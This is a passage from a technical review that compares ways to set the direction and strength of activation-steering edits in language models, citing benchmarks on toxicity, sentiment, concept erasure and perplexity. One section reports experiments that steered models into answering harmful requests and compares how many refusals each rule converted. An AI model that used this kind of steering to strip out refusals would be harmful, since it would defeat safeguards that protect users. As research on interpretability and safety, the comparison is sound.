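- The vocabulary must split into neutral words and pairs such as "father" and "mother", with the same odds within every pair.

Park and colleagues compared dual steering with Euclidean steering on Gemma-3-4B, using prompts from 10,000 web texts. They used more than 300 word pairs for changes such as a verb's base form to its third-person form, or English to French. With each method, they steered until the wanted words had 99.99% of the pairs' combined probability. They tracked that combined probability, the divergence of everything unrelated to the concept, and changes in the ranking of unrelated words. Dual steering did better on all three. After "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains", while Euclidean steering shifted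 much of it to the word "to" along the way.

The results were similar for MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions to images. Euclidean steering of the caption "a photo of one cat" towards dogs temporarily made a picture of a cat and a dog together its best match.

For several concepts, Euclidean steering did well when it followed the difference between average hidden states. It kept the pairs' combined probability fairly steady and the divergence low, although the ranking of unrelated words could still change. The direction of a Euclidean push can therefore matter more than the fact that it follows a straight line.

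The first assumption failed in practice because dual-steered states usually gave the concept a lower probability than real hidden states with the same projection onto the probe's direction. A target based on real hidden states could therefore stop a dual edit too early. The test prompts were also a favourable selection, because the model's three most likely next words all had to belong to the relevant word group and have a combined probability of at least 0.7.

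Dual steering also needs a correction when the model is very confident, because C then has almost no variation along w and the required step becomes very large. Park and colleagues add 0.005 times the identity matrix to C as the correction. A much larger multiple would turn the method back into Euclidean steering. They edited only the final layer, so the leak they found may be larger or smaller for edits in the middle of a network.

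### Changing the angle or the length

Pushing a hidden state along a fixed direction changes both its length and its angle to that direction. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated the two effects in seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used difference-of-means directions for truthfulness, toxicity and two sentiment datasets, and edited the hidden state of every token at a layer three quarters of the way through each network.

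The concepts depended almost entirely on the hidden state's angle. Rescaling every hidden state to length 1 changed a probe's accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. Probes given only the length were 45% to 58% accurate, close to chance.

The hidden state's length still affected the edited model's quality. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated each hidden state until its cosine with the concept direction reached a target, multiplied its length by a chosen factor, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. The edit sizes in the table are calculated for a hidden state of length 10 that starts at right angles to the concept direction. The other columns give the average perplexity as a multiple of the unedited model's.

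| Length factor | Edit size at cosine 0.7 | Perplexity at 0.3 | Perplexity at 0.5 | Perplexity at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.24 | 1.76 | 9.82 | 262.5 |
| 1.0 | 7.56 | 1.71 | 7.98 | 151.8 |
| 1.1 | 7.99 | 1.69 | 6.88 | 107.2 |
| 1.2 | 8.52 | 1.69 | 6.21 | 83.5 |

At a cosine of 0.7, the shortest of these edits did the most damage and the longest did the least, though their effects on the concept differed by at most 2.5 percentage points. An ordinary push without rescaling afterwards fits this pattern. For the same starting state, it has size 9.80 and stretches the hidden state to length 14. It often had much lower perplexity than the length-preserving rotation, and higher accuracy on MMLU.

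But even the best perplexity at strength 0.7 was more than 80 times the original, so none of these edits would be usable. At strength 0.3, the edits had already improved the concept scores by about 6 points, close to the most they achieved at any strength, and the length factor made almost no difference. Choosing the right length therefore helps mainly when the edit is too strong.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer hidden state leaves more room for information other than the concept. Another possible reason is that later layers add their output to the hidden state, so stretching it makes any faulty additions smaller relative to the whole. Laguna and colleagues got weaker results with cosine distance, which is also consistent with length mattering, though that comparison may have changed the edit size too.

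Another test bears on whether movement along high-variance directions should be penalized more or less. Aparin and Gaintseva kept the hidden state's length and concept angle fixed and rotated the rest of it by 0.2 radians. Perplexity rose by 15% to 21% for random directions and by 32% to 43% for the directions of greatest variance. This supports Nguyen and colleagues' weighting over Σ⁻¹, though each range comes from only two test cases. It isn't direct evidence against using the difference of means, a direction that may have high variance but also carries the concept.

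### Erasing and switching a concept

The choice of measure matters less when the aim is to erase a concept from a whole collection of hidden states. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average hidden state. It gives a formula for the edit that achieves this with the smallest average squared change. This edit is the smallest under every M, because each number in the hidden state must separately become uncorrelated with the label, and the best change to one number doesn't depend on the others.

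For one yes-or-no concept, LEACE moves the hidden state along the difference between the two groups' means, by an amount that depends on the probe's reading. This is the covariance-scaled edit that moves the state onto the surface where the reading equals its average. If the two groups in the earlier example are the same size, that surface is the probe's boundary.

Moving every hidden state in the example to that boundary by the shortest route requires an average squared change of 2.40, but the group averages still differ by (1.2, −0.6), so a new probe can tell the groups apart. LEACE makes the averages equal with an average squared change of 3.75. Removing each state's component along the difference of means also makes the averages equal, but requires a change of 4.65. INLP may have to repeat its projections many times because of this kind of leftover difference.

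*LEACE* reports a test of this on language models that removed part-of-speech information at every layer. Its method raised LLaMA 7B's loss on ordinary text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while an older method that ignores correlations between the numbers in the hidden state raised it to 3.24. The older method also lacks a constant term, which may explain some of the gap.

The smallest average change can still harm an unrelated task. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that if the cosine between two concept directions is ρ, a linear edit that deletes one concept and fully preserves the other must stretch some hidden states by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), or about 2.3 when ρ is 0.9.

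*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov et al., 2026) extends LEACE from erasing a concept to replacing it with another. It multiplies the LEACE edit by a strength β. At β = 1 the hidden state stops on the surface, and at β = 2 it ends the same distance past the surface, which reverses the concept. This second version, called LEACE-Switch, works in both directions, so an edit that turns horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses.

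MidSteer avoids this by giving the source concept the target's linear relationship to the hidden state. The probe for the source concept sets the size of the edit, which moves the hidden state in the direction from the source to the target. MidSteer's β has a different scale.

| β | LEACE-Switch | MidSteer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change |
| 0.5 | Concept half erased | Halfway from source to target |
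| 1 | Concept erased | Source becomes target |
| 2 | The two concepts swap | Target stronger than the source was |

If the target is a constant label that distinguishes nothing, MidSteer at β = 1 erases the source concept, just as LEACE does.

Gaintseva and colleagues compared LEACE-Switch and MidSteer with the standard edit for turning horses into motorcycles in the image generator SDXL. The standard edit reflects the hidden state along the difference of means, and LEACE-Switch reduces to it if the hidden states have zero mean and identity covariance. All three worked about equally well on prompts for horses. On prompts for motorcycles, the score for how well the images matched "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to about 53 with the standard edit and LEACE-Switch, but stayed at 70.7 with MidSteer.

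The cow images are more relevant to the choice of measure. The standard edit changed them by 42.7 on FID, which measures the difference between two sets of images, while LEACE-Switch changed them by 25.2. According to the formulas, both edits move hidden states along the difference of means, so LEACE-Switch did less damage by sizing the edit differently for each state.

The results for text were less clear. When toxicity was switched to helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat at β = 5, MidSteer lowered the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281. The score was 0.380 with the standard edit, which also badly damaged answers about unrelated concepts. However, β = 5 does not mean the same strength for each method. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which started at 0.265, MidSteer's best score was 0.245, while the standard edit reached 0.239 but damaged unrelated answers more.

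### The case for the Euclidean rule

The Euclidean edit needs only the probe, while an edit along Σw also needs an estimate of the covariance matrix Σ. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and estimates of them are noisy. If the hidden states were normally distributed with equal variance in every direction, the Σw estimated from 5,000 of them would have a cosine of about 0.74 with the true direction. With 50,000, the cosine would be about 0.96. Formulas that need the inverse of Σ, such as the one for LEACE, are even more sensitive to estimation error, because inverting Σ turns small errors in the low-variance directions into large ones.

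Real hidden states vary mostly along far fewer directions than they have dimensions, which makes the covariance matrix easier to estimate. In Llama-2-7B, MidSteer's results changed little beyond about 5,000 prompts, though Gaintseva and colleagues used 50,000 in their main experiments. Estimating the matrix took under half an hour for a 14-billion-parameter model and is needed only once per model. Someone who wants the covariance-scaled direction can also use the difference of means, which doesn't require the matrix.

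A better defence of the Euclidean rule is that nobody has settled which matrix to use. Σ⁻¹ and Σ shift the edit in opposite directions, and there is some evidence for each. In the two-number example, the Euclidean edit comes second under both measures, so it is a reasonable compromise for someone who can't test the alternatives on their own model.

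## Setting the size for each input or once for all

A fixed-scale shift is usually criticized for pushing some inputs too far and others not far enough. Zhang and colleagues make this argument about toxicity, because some prompts are much more toxic than others. Their method, GCAV, therefore uses the target-confidence rule.

As evidence, they show that more toxic prompts tend to get longer edits. But this would happen even if every prompt needed an edit of the same size, because the rule makes the size a linear function of the probe's logit for any input that needs an edit. The correlation therefore shows only that the probe tends to give more toxic prompts higher logits.

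A direct test would vary the edit size for each input and record the smallest edit that changes the answer and the largest that leaves the text intact. A single fixed size is a problem only if it falls outside this range for many inputs. This may well happen, because the edit strength at which a word's probability peaks depends on the context. In Karvonen's chess experiments, however, even near-perfect sizing gained only about 6 points over a single fixed size.

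### GCAV against a fixed shift

Zhang and colleagues compared GCAV with ActAdd, which uses a fixed strength, on Llama-2-7b and its chat version. One task used 1,000 very toxic prompts and 1,000 random ones. The other was to continue 1,000 negative film reviews in a positive tone. GCAV-Input labels its training examples by the prompt's instruction, while GCAV-Output keeps only those where the model's response matched the label.

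| Measure | Unedited | ActAdd | GCAV-Input | GCAV-Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, most toxic prompts, chat model | 0.181 | 0.162 | 0.123 | 0.088 |
| Toxicity, random prompts, chat model | 0.096 | 0.085 | 0.067 | 0.062 |
| Toxicity, most toxic prompts, base model | 0.415 | 0.403 | 0.349 | 0.396 |
| Toxicity, random prompts, base model | 0.112 | 0.106 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| Sentiment success, chat model | – | 0.424 | 0.501 | 0.557 |
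| Sentiment success, base model | – | 0.455 | 0.469 | 0.483 |

GCAV did better in every row, though mostly by small margins on the base model. But the methods also use different directions, the same weakness as in LiSeCo's comparison with ActAdd.

GCAV's scores seem to depend substantially on the probe's training data. GCAV-Input and GCAV-Output use the same sizing rule and differ only in that data. On the most toxic prompts, their scores differ by 0.035 in the chat model, which is almost as large as the difference between ActAdd and GCAV-Input. In the base model they differ by 0.047, and GCAV-Output is only 0.007 better than ActAdd. We therefore can't tell from the table how much of GCAV's advantage comes from sizing each edit separately.

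### Calibrating the threshold and abstaining

With GCAV, the user has to choose the target confidence. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, set their target by measuring whether the edit helps. Their method, MERA, trains a linear probe to predict how wrong the model's answer will be. It makes the shortest edit that lowers the predicted error to a threshold, and leaves an input unedited if its predicted error is already at or below that threshold.

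To set the threshold, they try ten values on about 250 labelled examples and keep the one that raises accuracy most. The gain must exceed a safety margin of

√(ln(2K/δ) / 2N)

where K is the number of thresholds, N is the number of examples and δ is the accepted chance of a false success. If no threshold passes, the method abstains from editing on the whole task. With 250 examples and δ = 0.01, the margin is 12.3 percentage points, so the method gives up every smaller improvement. The formula also assumes that each example's score lies between 0 and 1. The change in an answer's correctness can be −1, 0 or 1, and the same inequality then requires a margin twice as wide, so the guarantee is weaker than the paper claims.

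Hedström and colleagues tested six small language models on five classification tasks, reading the answer in two ways, for 60 combinations. In their main results, a fixed shift along a difference-of-means vector lowered accuracy in 25 combinations and raised it in 18. MERA's rule, applied to the same kind of vector, raised accuracy in 15 and left it unchanged in the other 45, although a second table in the paper shows an 8-point fall for one of those 45. Abstaining also left some correctable errors in place. On spam detection with the Qwen base model, the fixed shift corrected 24% of the errors and MERA's rule corrected none.

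This comparison uses the same type of vector throughout, but the fixed shift edited one layer, while MERA edited every layer and token. Part of the difference may come from the number of layers edited, since a separate test of MERA found that editing all layers worked better than editing only the best one. Hedström and colleagues also acknowledge that the edits could impair other abilities, which they did not measure.

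### The largest push that stays in distribution

GCAV and MERA set a lower limit on the edit, because the hidden state must move far enough to satisfy the probe. *In-Distribution Steering* sets an upper limit, adding the largest multiple αv of a difference-of-means vector v that keeps the edited state typical of the target class.

The researchers first reduce the hidden states to the directions that together account for 40% of their variance, because distances are hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions. They then measure the covariance-scaled distance from the target class's average, μ₁. The limit ε is the 95th percentile of this distance among real examples of the class. The squared distance is a quadratic in α, so the constraint becomes

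aα² + 2kα + c ≤ 0

with a = v·Σ⁻¹v, k = v·Σ⁻¹(h − μ₁) and c = (h − μ₁)·Σ⁻¹(h − μ₁) − ε². The largest α that satisfies it is

α = (−k + √(k² − ac)) / a

If k² − ac is negative, no multiple of v brings the hidden state inside the limit, so the rule uses α = −k/a, which brings it as close as possible.

In the earlier example, the variances are 4 and 1, and v = (2, 1). Here the class averages are (−1, −0.5) and (1, 0.5), with the boundary halfway between them. For two normally distributed numbers, ε is 2.45. From the average state without the concept, the edit reaches the boundary at α = 0.5 and the target average at α = 1, but the rule sets α = 2.73. This is more than five times the minimal edit, and it raises the probe's probability to 0.989. The rule also moves a hidden state already at the target average by 1.73 times v. It keeps edited states in distribution, but it pushes every input to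 the far edge of the target class.

The experiments compared this rule with a fixed shift and with MERA's rule, all using difference-of-means vectors. The table covers three tasks in which six models wrote free text. The researchers steered the models towards unwanted behaviour, such as answering harmful requests. Each cell gives two averages over the models. The first is the share of unwilling answers that the edit converted, which is negative if the behaviour became rarer. The second is perplexity.

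| Behaviour | In-distribution rule | MERA's rule | Fixed, multiplier 1.5 | Fixed, multiplier 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making up details | 0.25, 4.5 | 0.27, 4.8 | 0.06, 4.2 | 0.06, 4.2 |
| Preferring short-term rewards | 0.52, 3.9 | 0.49, 3.7 | 0.09, 3.6 | 0.05, 3.6 |
| Answering harmful requests | 0.86, 5.8 | −0.22, 14.5 | 0.66, 5.9 | 0.84, 5.1 |

The in-distribution rule did much better than the fixed shifts on the first two behaviours. On harmful requests, a multiplier of 1 did about as well and kept perplexity lower. MERA's rule produced gibberish there, but the researchers had calibrated its threshold only on spam messages. Hedström and colleagues calibrate the threshold for each task and abstain if no threshold works, so this result is weak evidence about their full method.

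The edits also differed in average size. In Gemma-2-2B, the fixed shift with a multiplier of 1 added an average of 0.08 times v over all layers and tokens. The in-distribution rule averaged 0.21 for making up details and 0.33 for short-term rewards, so it may have done better simply because its edits were larger. On harmful requests it averaged 0.12, about what a fixed multiplier of 1.5 should give. The rule converted 92% of the refusals and the fixed shift with a multiplier of 1.5 converted 69%, which favours adjusting the size for each input. But the fixed shift with a multiplier of 1 converted 93%, with more fluent text than either.

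### When the lower and upper limits conflict

Someone who uses both limits can take the shortest edit that satisfies them. In the example, a target confidence of 0.95 requires α = 1.97, which is within the upper limit of 2.73. A target of 0.9999 requires α = 5.10, so no edit along v satisfies both limits.

Merely crossing the boundary causes no conflict in this example. If both classes are equally common and normally distributed with the same covariance, even the fallback α = −k/a moves the hidden state to the target class's average logit, which is on the correct side of the boundary. This is not guaranteed for real hidden states, especially when the distance ignores 60% of the variance.

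What to do about a conflict depends on the purpose of the edit. Someone adjusting writing style can reasonably respect the upper limit and accept a weaker effect. A service that has promised to keep the probe's toxicity score below a cap should withhold the response rather than exceed the cap without saying so. A linguist can exclude inputs with conflicts and report how many there were. If conflicts are common, the direction or the layer is probably wrong, and changing the size won't help.

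### Sampled and gated strengths

Several methods from 2026 set the strength by trial or from the prompt. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (Becker, Chu and Lao, 2026) draws five strengths from a normal distribution and tests each by how much it changes the model's preference between two answers. Across ten datasets, the share of prompts that moved the intended way was 24.8 percentage points higher than with a fixed shift, and 16.8 points higher than with a set of constant strengths from −2 to 2. But the method could choose among strengths using the same quantity it was scored on. Its strengths were also mostly above 3, so the comparison changes the size of the shift as well as how it varies, though larger strengths did not go with better results across the datasets.

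Their distribution shifts towards larger strengths when the prompt is more similar to the steering vector, which makes sense if similarity indicates that the vector is relevant to the prompt. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) recommends the opposite, a weaker edit when the hidden state already aligns with the desired behaviour. This follows from the idea that such a state needs to move less. Experiments would be needed to determine which of these considerations matters more.

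Another approach sets the strength from the model's output, so it needs no probe. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes a rule that compares the next-token probabilities with and without a strong edit, and edits weakly where the strong edit changes little. But a small change could also mean that the input needs an even stronger edit, in which case the rule wrongly weakens it. The rule is also slow because it runs the model twice for each token, as *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) points out.

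### The case for one size

A per-input size is only as accurate as the probe's score for that input. If the probe scores a toxic hidden state as safe, GCAV leaves it unedited, while a fixed shift would still have moved it in the right direction. If the probe scores a harmless state as very toxic, GCAV gives it one of the largest edits.

A simple model shows when this outweighs the benefit. Suppose the required push varies across inputs with standard deviation s, and the probe estimates it with an error of standard deviation e. A fixed shift equal to the average required push is typically off by s, and a per-input edit is typically off by e. If the errors average zero and are unrelated to the true required push, the best rule is to start from the average and move a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of the way to the probe's estimate. The table gives the typical miss for each method when s is 1.

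| Error in the probe's estimate | Fixed shift | Per-input size | Compromise | Fraction moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.2 |

The error here includes any mismatch between the probe's boundary and the point where the model's answer changes, so even an accurate probe can have a large e. This could explain why Karvonen's fixed size did slightly better than his target logit. Nobody knows s or e in practice, but one can tune the fraction on held-out inputs, as one would a multiplier.

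Errors are likely to be worst on inputs unlike the probe's training data. *Conditional Optimal Bridge* therefore includes a gate that weakens the edit as the prompt becomes less familiar, and turns it off when the prompt is less familiar than every prompt in a reference set. This prevents a large edit based on a wrong probe reading, but it also means the edit offers no protection if such a prompt leads to toxic text.

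### What a fair comparison requires

A fair test keeps the direction, layers and token positions the same, but the direction doesn't have to be w. The probe can measure the hidden state while the push follows another unit vector u, such as the normalised difference of means. Raising the logit by c then takes a push of c/(w·u). The choice of direction matters. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found that the best direction for detecting truthfulness changed the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did, when both had the same side effect on unrelated text.

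The rules should also have the same average edit size. They should edit the same layers too, because a multiplier alone can be a poor measure of the total disturbance. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), raising a scaling factor soon had little further effect on the hidden states, while editing more layers kept moving them further.

A useful control would be to shuffle the per-input sizes among the inputs. This keeps the same set of sizes, including the zeros, but no longer matches them to the inputs. If the shuffled edits work as well as the originals, fitting the size to the input has no benefit. A second control would use one constant size on only the inputs to which the rule assigns a nonzero size. This would separate the effect of which inputs are edited from the effect of how far each hidden state moves.

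A comparison of the rules should report the flip rate and side effects over a range of average edit sizes. It should report results separately for inputs that needed no edit, since a per-input rule should do the least harm there. Tuning should use the same number of trials for each rule, on inputs outside the final test.

No study seems to have run this whole test, but two come fairly close. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* uses the same probe direction for a fixed shift and for two rules that edit only tokens on the wrong side of the boundary. The first rule moves the token's hidden state to a target, and the second reflects it across the boundary. If two hidden states are 1 and 4 units on the wrong side, moving them to a target 2 units past the boundary requires edits of 3 and 6 units, while reflecting them requires edits of 2 and 8 units.

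The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, then tried to undo the effect. All three rules restored much of the honesty and compassion and scored similarly. The fixed shift reduced general abilities the most and made the model repeat itself more in long conversations. But the target rule also reduced general abilities when it steered Llama towards honesty. The researchers tuned the layer, strength and token positions separately for each rule and did not match the average edit size across rules.

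Sadeghi and Becker's comparison is more closely matched. They steered three models towards saying "I don't know" to factual questions, using the same difference-of-means vector either on every question or only on those that a probe flagged. They compared the two methods at steering strengths that lost the same number of correct answers. The table shows how many more of the models' uncertain errors became "I don't know", in percentage points.

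| Model | Every question | Flagged questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12 | 25 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15 | 17 |

Sadeghi and Becker made their comparison at equal harm rather than equal average edit size, which is arguably better because users want to limit harm. The gain was large only in Qwen. The probe decided only whether to edit, and every flagged question got a push of the same size relative to its hidden state's length. The result therefore supports leaving some inputs alone, but it doesn't show that the others need pushes of different sizes.
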